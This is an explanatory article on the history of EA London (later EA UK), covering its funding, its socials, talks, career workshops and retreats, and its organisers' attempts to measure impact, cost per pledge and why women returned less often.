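# EA London's events: talks, socials, career workshops and retreats

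## What EA London was and who ran its events

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on what they find. Some give a large part of their income to charities that they think do an unusual amount of good per pound. Others choose or change careers with the same aim. They work on problems such as global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals, and catastrophes that could threaten future generations.

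EA London was the effective altruism group in London. It began as a volunteer project that ran monthly socials and occasional talks, hired its first paid organiser in June 2016, and became Effective Altruism UK (EA UK) in 2022. It had no formal membership, so its size depends on who is counted. In *Effective Altruism London Landscape*, David Nash (2019), who was running EA London at the time, reported 2,200 people on the mailing list and estimated that perhaps 100 to 200 came to an event about once a month. Most of those went to a subgroup, a smaller London group for people who shared a profession, cause, university or interest. Nash also guessed that fewer than a tenth of the Londoners who knew of effective altruism had any contact with EA London.

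### The organisations around it

Giving What We Can, founded in Oxford in 2009, asks people to publicly pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, gives career advice to people who want to do good. It ran some of the career workshops that EA London hosted. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started in 2011 as an umbrella organisation for the other two, according to *About CEA*. CEA runs the large EA Global conferences, including EA Global London, and funds some local groups.

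EA London was independent of CEA but had similar aims and a confusingly similar name, as its founder Sam Hilton pointed out in *Effective Altruism London* under the pen name weeatquince (2016). The two also worked closely together. Until 2016 CEA consisted of five largely autonomous teams, as the Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) explained when it reorganised them. So a London organiser could borrow a workshop from one team, contact people on another's mailing list and ask a third for money.

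### The volunteer years

Accounts differ on when the group began. *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the launch to March 2012, and Nash also gives 2012. But Hilton (2017), in *Lessons from a full-time community builder*, put the first social in April 2013, and the 2016 appeal also describes him as running EA activities in London "since 2013". Hilton was there, so April 2013 is probably the safer date for the first event. The earlier date may refer to a name or online page that existed before anyone met, but that is a guess.

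By 2015 the volunteers were holding open strategy meetings every quarter, where they split the work into projects and assigned a leader to each. *EA London Strategy Quarterly*, which Nash posted that September, covers the twelve weeks from late April to mid-July, when the group held a monthly pub social and some summer picnics, and filled two talks by the philosopher Peter Singer. Its membership on the event-listing site Meetup rose from 271 to 423, but the number of active members rose only from 102 to 116.

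EA London's weak point was a shortage of people to do the work. The workplace outreach team never met because its leader had no time, and the same person kept ending up organising events. The group still went from two events a month in January 2015 to about six a month by January 2016. Hilton, the main organiser, estimated spending roughly 200 hours on the group over that year, or about four hours a week. That was enough because most of the events were socials, which take very little preparation.

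### Paying for an organiser

Hilton wanted to find out what a paid organiser could do that wasn't possible in four hours a week. Some of the bigger events had sold out, and the group was turning down requests for speakers. The timing was also partly personal, because Hilton worked part time at the Treasury and was thinking of moving to a full-time job, which would have left at most an hour or two a week for EA London.

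The volunteers first sought funding from CEA. In 2015 they approached EA Ventures, a funding scheme that CEA was trying out, which wanted a more specific plan. Hilton then applied to Effective Altruism Outreach, the CEA team responsible for growing the movement, and it declined. Hilton's 2016 appeal published the reasons given by Kerry Vaughan, a member of that team. The team wanted any movement builder it paid to be a full member of its own staff, but it was short of people to manage new staff. It had not yet worked out exactly what local organisers should do. Vaughan also wanted "very high credence in the person" before hiring anyone, and did not have it yet. Most of these reasons concern what the team could handle in early 2016, and only the last counts against the London plan itself. The team still thought it "totally reasonable" for other people in the movement to pay for the post.

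So in February 2016 Hilton asked the people who came to the events for funding. Kit Harris, a donor known to many of them, offered to pay half the cost, up to £30,000, but only if others thought the project worth funding. The project needed at least £25,000 by 20 March, so the other donors had to give £12,500. If they fell short, EA London would shrink back to something like a monthly social. Hilton put the odds of raising enough at 65%. The job was to pay Hilton £10 an hour for 32 or 40 hours a week.

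The appeal also listed reasons to refuse it. Hilton's first estimates of the project's impact had been much higher than later ones, which suggested a bias in its favour. Most new social programmes fail. And a movement that spends money on its own growth helps nobody unless the people it recruits go on to do some good. This last objection applies to every EA London event, because an event helps people in poverty abroad only if someone who attends later acts differently.

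Enough donors said yes, and Hilton started in June. On 7 December 2016 the group became a registered charity, which let it reclaim tax on donations and pass money on to other organisations. *Effective Altruism UK*, the Charity Commission's register entry, lists "Effective Altruism London" only as a working name. The group's legal name was Effective Altruism UK from the start, but it didn't use that name in public until six years later.

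### From awareness to changed behaviour

Hilton's plan for the year used a three-stage model. People first become aware of the group, through Meetup, friends or the wider movement. Some then engage with it, which in practice meant coming to events. Some of those then change their behaviour by taking the Giving What We Can pledge, changing career or starting a project.

Hilton measured the awareness stage by counting names on Meetup, Facebook and the email list, engagement by attendance, and behaviour by what people reported in surveys. At the start of 2016, the estimates were more than 1,000 contacts, 600 people who had come to an event, 75 regulars, and at least 25 people whose behaviour had changed significantly.

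The figure of 25 is by far the least reliable. Hilton had asked 21 regular attendees how much EA London's events had affected what they did, on a scale from 1 (no effect) to 4 (a big effect). Six answered 3 or 4. Applying that share to all the regulars gave about 21 people, and Hilton raised this to 25 to allow for a career workshop after which nine people had changed their plans. The estimate relies on a few people's self-reports, with no comparison to what they would have done anyway. Hilton used the same kind of self-report to predict the results of the paid year, and later blamed it for predictions that turned out too high.

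Hilton acknowledged that the model also left out some effects. Two people might meet at a social and start a project together, or someone who had been keen at university might stay involved because there was a group to go to. A count of new contacts or new pledges misses both effects. The organiser should want many newcomers at every event if value comes from moving strangers through the three stages, but having many newcomers may even get in the way if value comes from useful meetings between people who already care.

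The model was also in some tension with the stated aims. It starts with awareness, which was to take a good deal of Hilton's time, but growth was only Hilton's third aim, after working out the best ways of building an engaged community and supporting the people already in it. CEA's outreach team had warned that movements can grow too fast. Newcomers may join with a mistaken idea of what effective altruism is, or outnumber the people who can explain it.

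### Where the first paid year's time went

The paid year ran from 3 June 2016 to 7 June 2017. Hilton published an approximate breakdown of the hours afterwards:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Events (socials, talks, workshops) | 22% |
| Awareness raising (newsletter, advertising, website, speaking) | 22% |
| Subgroups (students, policy, finance, animal welfare and others) | 16% |
| Strategy, including quarterly reviews | 12% |
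| Impact measurement | 7% |
| Operations (charity paperwork, accounts, insurance, volunteers) | 7% |
| Collaboration with other EA organisations | 7% |
| Experiments and campaigns | 6% |
| One-to-one support, Facebook groups, interns | 1% |

A full-time organiser spent about one day a week on events and about as long on publicity. For anyone planning a similar programme, this table is probably a better guide than the summary of the same write-up, where Hilton attributed 80% of "project time" to events, publicity and marketing. The table also covers necessary work on strategy, measurement, paperwork and collaboration, which together took a third of the year. Without that work, events, publicity and campaigns make up about three-quarters of the time, which is roughly consistent with Hilton's figure.

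The 6% for experiments looks low for a project whose first aim was to learn what works. Hilton conceded that structured experiments had received less time than planned, while subgroups and impact measurement had taken more.

EA London spent £19,510 in the year, including £17,860 on staff time, £855 on marketing and £630 on its roughly 70 events, or about £9 per event. Spending was low partly because Hilton gave up about £15,000 of salary. Counting that and gifts in kind, the total came to nearly £35,000. Hilton left out volunteers' hours because it was hard to tell which were work and which were simply taking part.

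Only rougher figures are available for later years. In its annual report for 2022–23, Effective Altruism UK (2023) attributed 30% of staff and volunteer time to one-to-one coaching, 20% to community events and 10% to events run by subgroups. Its 2024–25 report (Effective Altruism UK, 2025) gives the same percentages. Both reports describe them as rough estimates made after the fact, and the identical numbers suggest that nobody measured again for the later report. Still, the growth in one-to-one work since Hilton's year is too large to be explained by rounding.

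### Nash, Morgan and the grant from CEA

Hilton handed over gradually during 2017, went back to the civil service and stayed on as a trustee. Nash and Holly Morgan took over, both part-time. Nash had volunteered with the group for three years and had in effect been running it since early summer. Morgan had helped found the group and had previously run The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving.

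For 2018 they again asked donors for funding, seeking £32,945 by 8 December 2017. Of this, £12,625 would pay Nash for three days a week as community director, with the job of raising attendance at events for people already committed to effective altruism. Another £16,441 would pay a strategy director for four days a week. The rest would cover £2,310 of event costs, insurance and other expenses, plus a small reserve. Morgan was the intended strategy director but had been a trustee of the charity, so the board advertised the post openly. If they had raised less than £15,000, they would have kept only Nash, for two days a week. They raised what they needed.

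Effective Altruism UK reported that all the funds for community building before 1 January 2019 came from donors in London, largely people who had been to the events or found the group's material useful. CEA has funded the work since then. In 2019, three years after its outreach team had declined to pay for a London organiser, CEA gave a grant for Nash to work full time, while Morgan left to study independently. EA London kept its own trustees and wrote its own strategy, but its organisers no longer had to raise money from the people who came to their events.

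Lynn Tan joined Nash as co-director in 2022. The website and newsletter took the name EA UK that August. Nash explained in *EA London rebranding to EA UK* that the change was meant to reach people outside the cities that already had paid organisers. The charity spent about £240,000 in 2022–23, but only £93,320 of that went on its own community building. Nearly all the rest went on grants to other organisations and two individuals, from money donors had given for that purpose.

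By the time Nash's successors were chosen, the job had shrunk back to something like Hilton's. In June 2025 the board advertised for a new director of "a one-person organisation" with at least nine months of funding in hand (Effective Altruism UK, *EA UK is hiring a new Director*). It has since appointed Gergő Gáspár, who had built up the national EA group in Hungary. He planned to hire one or two more people for operations, community work and events (Effective Altruism UK, *Announcing the new Director of EA UK*).

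## Running each kind of event, and what went wrong

In the twelve months to the end of July 2017, EA London ran 74 events: 23 socials, 16 talks, 14 workshops, 10 career networking events and 11 others. Based on the attendance figures in *Lessons from a full-time community builder*, socials and talks averaged about 26 people, networking events about 20 and workshops about 17. Some of the worst problems came at larger events.

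### Socials

The monthly pub social was open to anyone, had no programme and needed little more than a venue and an announcement. More people first came to EA London through a social than through any other kind of event. Typical turnout rose from about 25 to about 50 during Hilton's paid year, and the record by early October 2017 was 66. Nash later reported that some of that year's socials drew 70 or more, so the record may have been broken again before Christmas.

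Those crowded evenings were the best-attended socials EA London had held, but they served committed members badly. Quite a few of the people there were new and had little interest in altruism, effectiveness, or both. One person can have perhaps five or six proper conversations in an evening, however full the pub is, so useful meetings became less likely as the crowd grew and a smaller share of it cared about the subject. Interested newcomers had the same problem, and because they knew fewer people, they couldn't easily seek out the regulars. Nash thought both groups became less likely to return, and that newcomers who had a dull evening might also be less open to the ideas when they came across them online.

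In summer 2018 a member ran two focus groups, one of four men and one of three women, with the people who came to events most often. They had enjoyed the pub socials at first, but after a while found them "quite often the same conversation really". Newcomers needed the basic ideas explained, and two regulars who had got past the basics one month might not find each other the next. One participant had stopped going to pub socials altogether. Some also doubted that they were the right people to explain effective altruism. All seven had kept coming to some events, so people who stopped coming may have had different complaints.

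EA London later split the socials into one for newcomers and one for veterans. This dealt with the repetition but probably left newcomers with fewer experienced people to talk to. It did not solve the problem of size, as the socials still usually drew more than 50 people. A member who knew about 75 people in the community recognised only a third of the attendees at most events, and Nash was the only person who knew everyone.

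Part of the trouble with the socials was probably where people heard about them. EA London had 682 members on Meetup.com by January 2016. In *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt*, Nash (2019) explained that the group had since dropped the site because it often gave people a worse impression of effective altruism. Nash thought people mostly join Meetup to find friends or a hobby, so it raised attendance but brought few people who wanted to change how they gave or worked. On Facebook the organisers could message people as they joined, and they could rewrite their own website at any time. When another organiser asked whether Meetup had done harm or just less good than Facebook, Nash replied that it "seemed to have negative value" when used in the default way. A closed Meetup group, with questions to answer before joining, might still work. This was an organiser's judgement rather than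 the result of a trial, but it fits the complaints about the socials.

Smaller socials could struggle to keep people coming back. EA London tried picnics, hikes, films and restaurant meals alongside the pub. *General lessons on how to build EA communities* (2017) describes a dinner that Hilton also began hosting at home for friends who lived nearby. Eighteen people came to the first one and had a great time, so Hilton held it every other Monday. Attendance fell to 15, then 12, then about 10, because the novelty had gone and anyone who missed a dinner could come to the next. Hilton thought any community would decline this way if left alone, and recommended a supply of new people and ideas, subgroups for long-standing members to graduate to, and deliberate introductions between people likely to become friends. The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the big pub socials, where new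 people were part of the problem.

Who arrives early also matters. Fifteen minutes into one social, Hilton noticed eight men and no women, and the first women to arrive said they felt out of place. *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* found that men generally outnumbered women at the pub socials. Women in the 2018 focus group recalled clumsy advances at socials and repeated messages from someone they had met, though they did not think EA London was worse than other places. One remembered thinking that the person who had brought the man along should step in, and the men in the room seemed oblivious.

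Hilton advised acting early and individually, by telling someone who drinks too much and is rude not to come again, or, if someone has come to plug a product, writing to them before they attend another event. This depends on an organiser seeing or hearing about the behaviour, which is much harder with 60 people in a pub than with 15.

### Talks and no-shows

A talk gives people a reason to come even if they have never heard of the group. Slightly over half of attendances at EA London's talks in 2016–17 were by people at their first event. Regulars in the focus groups also came for the speakers, particularly those from organisations they did not yet know. A small talk needed a speaker, a room and some publicity. A big one also needed ticketing, which produced the useful figures.

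Hilton, posting as weeatquince, reported the turnout at the three largest events of 2015, which were two talks (presumably the two by Peter Singer) and a career workshop run by 80,000 Hours. A later career workshop for students at the London School of Economics (LSE) is a useful fourth example.

| Event | Tickets or sign-ups | People who came | No-show rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger talk, 2015 | 400 | about 330 | 18% |
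| Smaller talk, 2015 | 150 | about 110 | 27% |
| 80,000 Hours workshop, 2015 | 79 | 21 | 73% |
| LSE career workshop | nearly 300 | 80 | about 73% |

EA London turned people away from the sold-out 2015 events, yet about 70 places at the larger talk, 40 at the smaller one and 58 at the workshop went unused. The waste was serious at the workshop, where almost three-quarters of the places went to people who did not attend.

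Organisers can make up for no-shows at talks by overbooking. At the no-show rates of 2015, an organiser with a 150-seat hall could release 180 tickets and expect between 132 and 149 people. Releasing 205 would fill the hall at the higher no-show rate, but at the lower one about 19 people would be without a seat. It makes sense to plan for the lower rate and keep a waiting list.

Workshops are harder to plan for. By the same arithmetic, filling 40 places takes about 150 sign-ups. But if those people turned up at the same rate as for a talk, at least 110 would arrive, which is too many for a workshop. Asking people to confirm a few days beforehand, and giving unconfirmed places to others, looks safer than overbooking nearly fourfold.

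Money may explain part of the difference. EA London sold tickets that year and raised more for charity from them than it spent, whereas signing up for a workshop may have been free. An evening listening to a famous speaker is also easier to turn up for than several hours of thinking about one's career. Four events are too few to separate these explanations, though strikingly, almost exactly the same share of people who signed up failed to attend each of the two workshops.

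The appeal's evidence for what a talk achieves was that 79% of attendees at one talk said, as they left, that they would "think more where they donated". This is only a vague intention.

### Career workshops

Workshops took more effort from everyone, and they needed someone who could teach the material. EA London usually borrowed that person from 80,000 Hours or another organisation. In December 2016, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe of Giving What We Can led a 90-minute evening session on how to choose a charity at a community centre. The session was advertised on The Lecture List, a website for public talks, and took participants through a step-by-step process for finding charities that suited their values and did a lot of good.

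The 2015 workshop had the most dramatic results of any early event. Of the 21 people who came, nine (43%) changed their career plans, including four (19%) who took the Giving What We Can pledge on the spot. The appeal to donors led with the 19% figure. As shares of the 79 people who signed up, the figures drop to 11% and 5%, which are the ones an organiser needs when deciding how widely to advertise.

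The first pair probably overstates the workshop's effect too. If three-quarters of those who signed up stayed away, the 21 who came were presumably the keenest, and some may have been about to change course anyway. A new career plan also may not lead to a new job. Even after heavy discounting, four pledges from one session is a lot for a volunteer group, and it is easy to see why Hilton wanted more workshops.

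At the LSE, students at the freshers' fair were keen to learn how to do good with their careers, and Facebook advertisements brought in more, so lack of demand was not the problem. These students still had career decisions to make, and 80,000 Hours had advice for people in their position.

### Professional networking

EA London ran events by profession for people already in work, mainly in finance and policy. To start the finance group, the organisers listed everyone they knew who worked in finance and cared about effective altruism, then asked the mailing list for more names. As a result, the first event had a good number of interesting people, who could bring colleagues without embarrassment. Kit Harris, who had offered to match the first year's funding, ran the finance events.

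Hilton attributed much of their success to what the essay calls gatekeeping, which means anything that narrows who comes. It can be as light as advertising in only one place or as strict as an invitation-only guest list. A form might ask which area of finance the applicant works in, which puts off people who don't work in finance. The first finance event attracted wealthy financiers who would not have come to an ordinary EA London event. Turnout was similar to an average social, though it took more advertising. This suggests that busy people will come if they expect the other attendees to be relevant to them, which they could not count on at the open socials.

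EA London put a lot of effort into bringing the same ideas to one large finance company and found very little interest, although one wealthy senior employee took the pledge. Hilton guessed that most people there measured their worth by what they earned.

Civil servants posed a different problem, because they needed to see how effective altruism applied to their work. The official in charge of £13 billion of overseas aid told Hilton that it was interesting but did not see how to use it in the job. The events became easier to run after Hilton worked with 80,000 Hours on how civil servants could use their careers to do good, because Hilton then had advice to give them. One woman used contacts from the policy events to set up an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, a body of MPs and peers who look at how policy affects people not yet born.

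Hilton turned these cases into a rough formula for the benefit of reaching a new audience:

Benefit = A × (P × O) × (I × O)

A is access, how easily the organiser can reach these people. P is their propensity to take up the ideas, I is how much they could achieve if they did, and O is the offer, the help effective altruism can give them. The offer appears twice because it affects both whether people come and what they can do afterwards. Because the terms multiply, one near-zero term brings the whole product close to zero. The finance company had low propensity, while the civil servants had a weak offer until the careers research existed. In September 2018 Hilton added a note saying that the model no longer seemed particularly useful compared with others one could invent, but he stood by most of the advice. It works best as a prompt to ask, before booking a room, what these people will leave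 with that they could not have got elsewhere.

### Reading groups and cause-area meetings

Reading groups, such as the one on research methods, suited people who had outgrown the introductory conversation. A regular in the focus groups said that a reading group "keeps me really disciplined" about getting through a reading list. The practical advantage of these groups is that people commit to a series at the start. Risto Uuk, replying to Nash's post with experience from Estonia, found study groups much more useful than one-off events, partly because nobody had to persuade members to come each time. This commitment also makes it hard for newcomers to join halfway through.

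Some groups worked towards a decision instead. Several people had told Hilton that justice and equality mattered to them morally, but Hilton found very little effective altruist writing to give them. So Hilton set up a working group to decide where people with those values should give £1,000. It brought in people who were new to effective altruism and who had a real choice to make at the end.

The most active of the cause-area groups was Effective Animal Altruism London, which worked mostly independently. It reached an estimated 320 people in 2018 through talks, themed socials and question-and-answer sessions. The group was limited by time rather than money. Organising took about five hours a week, not counting the events themselves, while the main organiser usually found free venues and guessed that venue hire had cost less than £250 over two years. The organiser began with a broad audience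 and gradually shifted towards animal charity staff and people already inclined to help animals, and came to think that a local group should set up a separate animal group only under quite specific conditions.

Dividing people by cause has a drawback for a movement that asks them to compare causes. One man in the focus groups cared about animals but had never been to an animal event, because he specialised in something else. Hilton worried about this when deciding which subgroups to encourage, and opposed one on effective arts charities. Few people choosing between causes with an open mind would choose the arts, so the group would mostly have attracted people who had already made up their minds. Groups on justice, climate change and systemic change seemed more promising, since each might plausibly turn out to be a priority.

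### Open strategy meetings

The quarterly strategy meetings were open to anyone and sometimes shaped EA London's plans. In the winter before the first paid year, attendees considered and rejected a plan to spread effective altruism to as many people as possible. In September 2017, 26 people discussed the draft plan for 2018, which members would soon be asked to pay for, and the organisers changed it in response.

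The people who attended were less sure that the meetings were useful. Focus-group participants said that the meetings took a lot of time, and one said that "a lot of people in the room are not particularly well informed" about the decisions. This is a fair worry, because a member who comes once a quarter can say whether the socials have become dull but will struggle to choose between outreach strategies. The meetings also drew mostly men, which matters more than it would at a social because the people present set the plans for everyone else.

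### Retreats

A retreat gives people days together instead of an evening, but requires beds, meals and travel. Of the 33 people on EA London's 2017 retreat, nine (27%) changed their minds about which cause mattered most and five (15%) changed their career plans. No pub social had comparable results. But people who give up a weekend to think about doing good are unusually ready to change their minds, and *Lessons from a full-time community builder* appeared only months after the retreat, too soon to know which changes would last.

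In 2018 EA London held three retreats in quick succession at the EA Hotel, a guesthouse in Blackpool for people working on effective altruism projects. The first two were a Life Review Weekend and a Careers Week. The third, from 31 August to 3 September, combined a holiday with an unconference, a gathering where attendees propose and lead the sessions. It had 26 guests, some of whom had stayed on from the earlier retreats, and three organisers. As far as the organisers could remember, it got the worst feedback of any event that year.

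Seventeen people filled in the form on the last evening. One question asked whether anything had made them feel uncomfortable or unwelcome, and told them to leave it blank if not. Six answered, and four of the six mentioned gender:

- One felt the atmosphere change on the Friday evening, as new people arrived, into something "too 'male Oxbridge graduate'".
- A man found the event "quite a lot more male than the careers week" and thought this had changed what people talked about.
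- One had heard a somewhat sexist comment and did not know what to do, because the organisers had spent too little time on the code of conduct.
- One described people arriving without proper hellos and forming cliques on the first night, and said that some women and queer men felt pushed aside and talked over.

The man who made the comparison had called Careers Week "one of the most diverse EA events I have been to" only days before, and found it welcoming for that reason. Both retreats had the same building and some of the same guests, so the contrast is more informative than a complaint about a single event. But the retreats differed in more than gender balance. Careers Week had a shared subject to work on, whereas an unconference depends on guests mixing well enough to run their own sessions. The people arriving on Friday also joined a group that already knew each other.

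These comments were used as evidence in an online argument about whether alienating conversations explained why women returned to EA London's events less often than men. The person who posted them thought they strongly suggested that such conversations were a real problem. A critic replied that only the sexist remark was an example of this and that the other three were complaints about the "vibe". The critic also worried that repeated warnings about giving offence would make men avoid talking to women at all. Another commenter thought the difference was one of taste, because some women like a combative, interrupting style and some men dislike it, and argued that a formal system for reporting sexist comments would create more strife than it prevented. The original poster conceded much of the point about the vibe, and suggested that icebreakers and saying hello to people would be easy and useful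 whatever the explanation.

The critics were right that four comments from one residential weekend cannot explain who comes back to a pub social in London. But people were talked over or ignored on arrival, and an organiser can act on that without settling the wider argument. The 11 blank answers do not prove that everyone else was comfortable, and if only guests filled in the form, nine guests gave no feedback at all. The complaints suggest changes to the first evening. Organisers could introduce new arrivals to those already there, go through the code of conduct, and name someone to whom people can report inappropriate comments.

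## Judging whether the events worked

EA London's most thorough attempt to measure its own results came after its first paid year. In *Lessons from a full-time community builder*, Hilton estimated that about 70 events had drawn 900 different people, of whom 240 came more than once. Hilton credited the group with 18 large behaviour changes, of which 12 were Giving What We Can pledges and six were other changes of similar size. Another 174 people had made smaller changes to what they believed or did, including ten who had taken Giving What We Can's trial pledge.

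This was a self-assessment, but Hilton used a fairly strict test for large changes. Hilton had to believe that the person could give evidence of having already acted, so a new plan was not enough. The count also left out university groups, where Hilton knew of three more pledges. The 174 smaller changes are much weaker evidence because they mix actions with changes of mind. Hilton described all these figures as calculated estimates, and some of the attendance records were incomplete.

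Monthly attendance at EA London's events roughly doubled in a year, from about 90 in June to September 2016 to 145 in March to June 2017 and 190 in June to September 2017. The first and last periods cover the same months, so the season doesn't explain the growth. But Hilton found no sign of an increase in the rate at which people were changing their behaviour or newcomers were getting involved. Either the bigger events were failing to engage new people or the data were too patchy to tell.

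This is a difficulty for the three-stage model of awareness, engagement and changed behaviour. When a commenter asked what evidence supported the model, Hilton replied that he had based it on treating movement building as a marketing funnel and had no specific evidence from community building. Without such evidence, higher attendance is only a weak reason to think the events did more good.

### Which newcomers came back

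Hilton also counted how many people at their first EA London event attended another within 50 days. These figures cover August 2016 to July 2017. The last column shows the share of newcomers who returned.

| Event type | Events | Total attendances | Newcomers | Returned within 50 days | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 23 | 594 | 263 | 48 | 18% |
| Workshop | 14 | 240 | 156 | 19 | 12% |
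| Career networking | 10 | 199 | 106 | 8 | 8% |
| Talk | 16 | 417 | 221 | 15 | 7% |
| Other | 11 | 130 | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Total | 74 | 1,580 | 769 | 101 | 13% |

The four main formats each brought in roughly 11 to 14 newcomers per event. Socials produced the most returning newcomers because a larger share of their newcomers came back. The gap between socials and talks is too large to be explained by chance, but a gap as large as the one between socials and workshops would arise by chance about one time in ten.

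The formats attracted different people, so the table doesn't show that socials work best, or what would have happened if the audience for a talk had gone to the pub instead. People who choose a pub social are partly looking for company, and a monthly social gives them an easy way to find it again within 50 days. Someone who came to hear a particular speaker may have had nothing similar to return to for months. Ranking the formats by the table would also put the "other" events first, although only 23 newcomers went to them and the category has no common format.

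Returning to events is also only a step towards changing how someone gives or works. People can enjoy several socials without making any such change, while a workshop that changes somebody's career plan may have succeeded even if that person never attends again.

The 50-day limit also excludes people who took longer to return. In the attendance records for June 2016 to March 2018, about a quarter of the people who came at least once came again, compared with 13% of newcomers in the table. Some people probably took more than 50 days to return, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the longer records include regulars who had joined before June 2016.

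### What a large change cost

Hilton estimated that volunteers would have achieved a third of the effect on behaviour without the donors' funding, based on the number and size of events in earlier years. On that estimate, the funding led to 12 of the 18 large changes, including eight of the 12 pledges.

EA London spent £19,510, so each of those 12 changes cost about £1,630. Including gifts in kind and the salary Hilton gave up raises the total to £34,800, or £2,900 per change. Hilton acknowledged that the higher figure assumes all of that extra salary would have been donated.

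The cost per change depends heavily on the one-third estimate. If volunteers would have managed half of the large changes on their own, the funding would deserve credit for nine, at about £2,170 each in cash or £3,870 with forgone wages. Hilton used a rounded figure of $2,000 per change and compared it with about $1,000 at other organisations that promote effective altruism, itself an uncertain estimate based on talking to people who worked there. Hilton concluded that EA London was somewhat less effective than those organisations but of the same order of magnitude, and made no strong recommendation for or against paying organisers in other cities.

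A commenter, whom Hilton addressed as Rob, thought this undersold the result. The commenter argued that if CEA already had most of the money it could use, a group half as cost-effective would still be well worth funding. Spending $2,000 to gain a pledge also compared well with giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, because a new pledger would cover the cost by giving 10% of their income for only about one extra year. For example, someone earning £30,000 would give £3,000 in a year, slightly more than even the higher cost per change. The commenter also expected members of a local community to give for longer, and to better charities, than the average pledger.

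He worried that if Hilton could have done something much more useful with his time that year, the real cost was far higher than the accounts suggested. Hilton replied that he would probably have stayed in government, without much impact, and that he doubted he could have found funding for another effective altruism project. The year had not hurt his career either, since he returned to the civil service on a promotion. This mostly answers the worry about lost work. But if Hilton would otherwise have earned and donated another £15,000, as the higher cost estimate assumes, it is harder to say that the year cost little.

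More recent figures support the commenter's view of what a pledge is worth. In its *2025 Impact evaluation*, Giving What We Can estimates that the average new pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime, including about $15,000 of effective giving that it credits to its own work. It advises its partners to value the work of gaining a new pledge at $10,000. Even if EA London's whole cost, including forgone wages, were attributed to the eight extra pledges, each would have cost £4,350, or somewhat over $5,000 at the exchange rate implied by Hilton's figures.

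That is a comfortable margin, but it assumes that people who pledged in London in 2016 or 2017 behaved like the average pledger in a much later model. Giving What We Can also found that people stop giving sooner than it had thought. However, it now values the work of gaining a trial pledge at $2,000, and EA London's ten trial pledges added nothing to the cost calculation because they counted only as smaller changes.

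The calculation also leaves out other possible benefits. Students founded groups at LSE and University College London as a direct result of their involvement with EA London, and the organisers introduced a climate scientist to a wealthy entrepreneur looking for a next project. Hilton also thought the community helped people stay committed after university, but admitted having no good evidence of this.

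### Why the forecast was too high

Before the year began, Hilton predicted 20 to 55 pledges on top of what volunteers would achieve, but the result was about eight. The forecast for all large changes was 30 to 85, and the result was 12. The attendance forecasts were more accurate. EA London expected the funding to bring in 400 to 800 extra people and 50 to 250 who came more than once, and Hilton's estimates for the year were 600 and 160.

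Hilton blamed the surveys. People had rated the effect of EA London's events on their behaviour at eight out of eight, but could give no clear evidence of a change when Hilton asked. They may well have been sincere, since someone who has enjoyed the events and agrees with the ideas can easily credit the group for things they already did or mean to do.

The surveys don't explain the whole error, though. The 2016 appeal had used two forecasting methods. The first was based on experience in London, including the surveys, and suggested 80 to 135 significant changes. The second assumed that money spent in London would produce results at roughly the rate Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours reported, and gave 20 to 40 pledges. Hilton mainly used the second method but raised the top of the range because the first had given a higher figure. Even the low end of the second forecast, which did not rely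 on the surveys, was more than twice the actual result. It looks as if a local group could not gain pledges as cheaply as a specialist organisation, at least in its first paid year.

Some of the missing changes may have come later. Hilton pointed to people who had joined before the paid year and had since taken on larger roles, such as Sanjay Joshi, who founded the charity evaluator SoGive. A twelve-month count will miss people who take three years to change direction. But an organiser could explain almost any disappointing result this way, so the claim needs evidence from a follow-up survey.

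A comparison group would help with the other problem, that people overstate what an event did for them. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, used one to study a 2023 conference in Australia that volunteers organised with CEA's support. They asked about attitudes and recent behaviour before the conference and six months later, and got complete answers from 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees. On 20 measures, they found no change they were willing to credit to the conference.

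The study was too small to rule out modest effects. One commenter estimated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a small effect, and that a good test would need around 200 people in each group. The study could also miss large effects on a few people. EA London's 18 large changes came from 900 attendees, or 2%, so a group of 38 would contain fewer than one on average. EA London could have made a similar comparison using the many people who signed up for its career workshops but didn't come, although they were probably less keen from the start than those who did.

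### Counting repeat attendances

For 2018, EA London gave its community director a new target of maximising repeat attendances, which are total attendances minus the number of different people who attended. The group reasoned that people come back when the last event was worth their time, so each return is a rough sign that it helped someone. The figure for 2016–17 would have been roughly 680, based on the 1,580 attendances in the table above and the 900 people in Hilton's assessment, though the dates of the two counts differ by about two months.

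The organisers narrowed the measure to events and meetings for people who already wanted to do good and were willing to change how they did it. Each one also had to help them have more impact in a particular area. An ordinary pub social would not count, but a one-to-one meeting would, and so would a finance group meeting if EA London had sent the person there. The organisers expected 390 such repeat attendances and 13 pledges in 2018. This forecast was far more modest than the one for the first paid year.

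This measure was better than counting attendees, but it treats very different results as equal. One person who comes 20 times adds 19 repeat attendances, and so do 19 people who each come twice. A first visit adds nothing, so the 2015 career workshop would have scored zero, despite its four pledges, if nobody there had ever attended another EA London event.

Measuring events by attendance also rewards an organiser for attracting people with free evenings. Nash, whose job was to raise attendance, wrote in 2019 that the people likely to have the most impact were probably busy with their work, and that a group trying to maximise attendance might miss them. The 2018 plan partly allowed for this, as the organisers intended to rely mainly on case studies of individual people and projects, and to count new groups and career changes as well.

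### Why women came back less often

A typical pub social was about 70% male. To find out why, a member of the group worked with Nash on the attendance records from 5 June 2016 to 8 March 2018. Nash used software to guess each person's gender from their name and corrected some of the results by hand, so there are probably a few mistakes. *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* has the results:

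| Events attended | Women | Men | Share who were women |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 601 | 681 | 47% |
| At least 2 | 120 | 208 | 37% |
| At least 4 | 37 | 94 | 28% |
| At least 7 | 12 | 44 | 21% |

EA London attracted nearly as many women as men, but only 20% of the women came to a second event, compared with 31% of the men. If women had returned at the men's rate, about 184 would have come again instead of 120. A later article by the same member lists 33 men and eight women as attending seven or more events, but those figures cover only people who attended seven to 19. Adding the 11 men and four women who attended at least 20 gives the table's totals of 44 men and 12 women.

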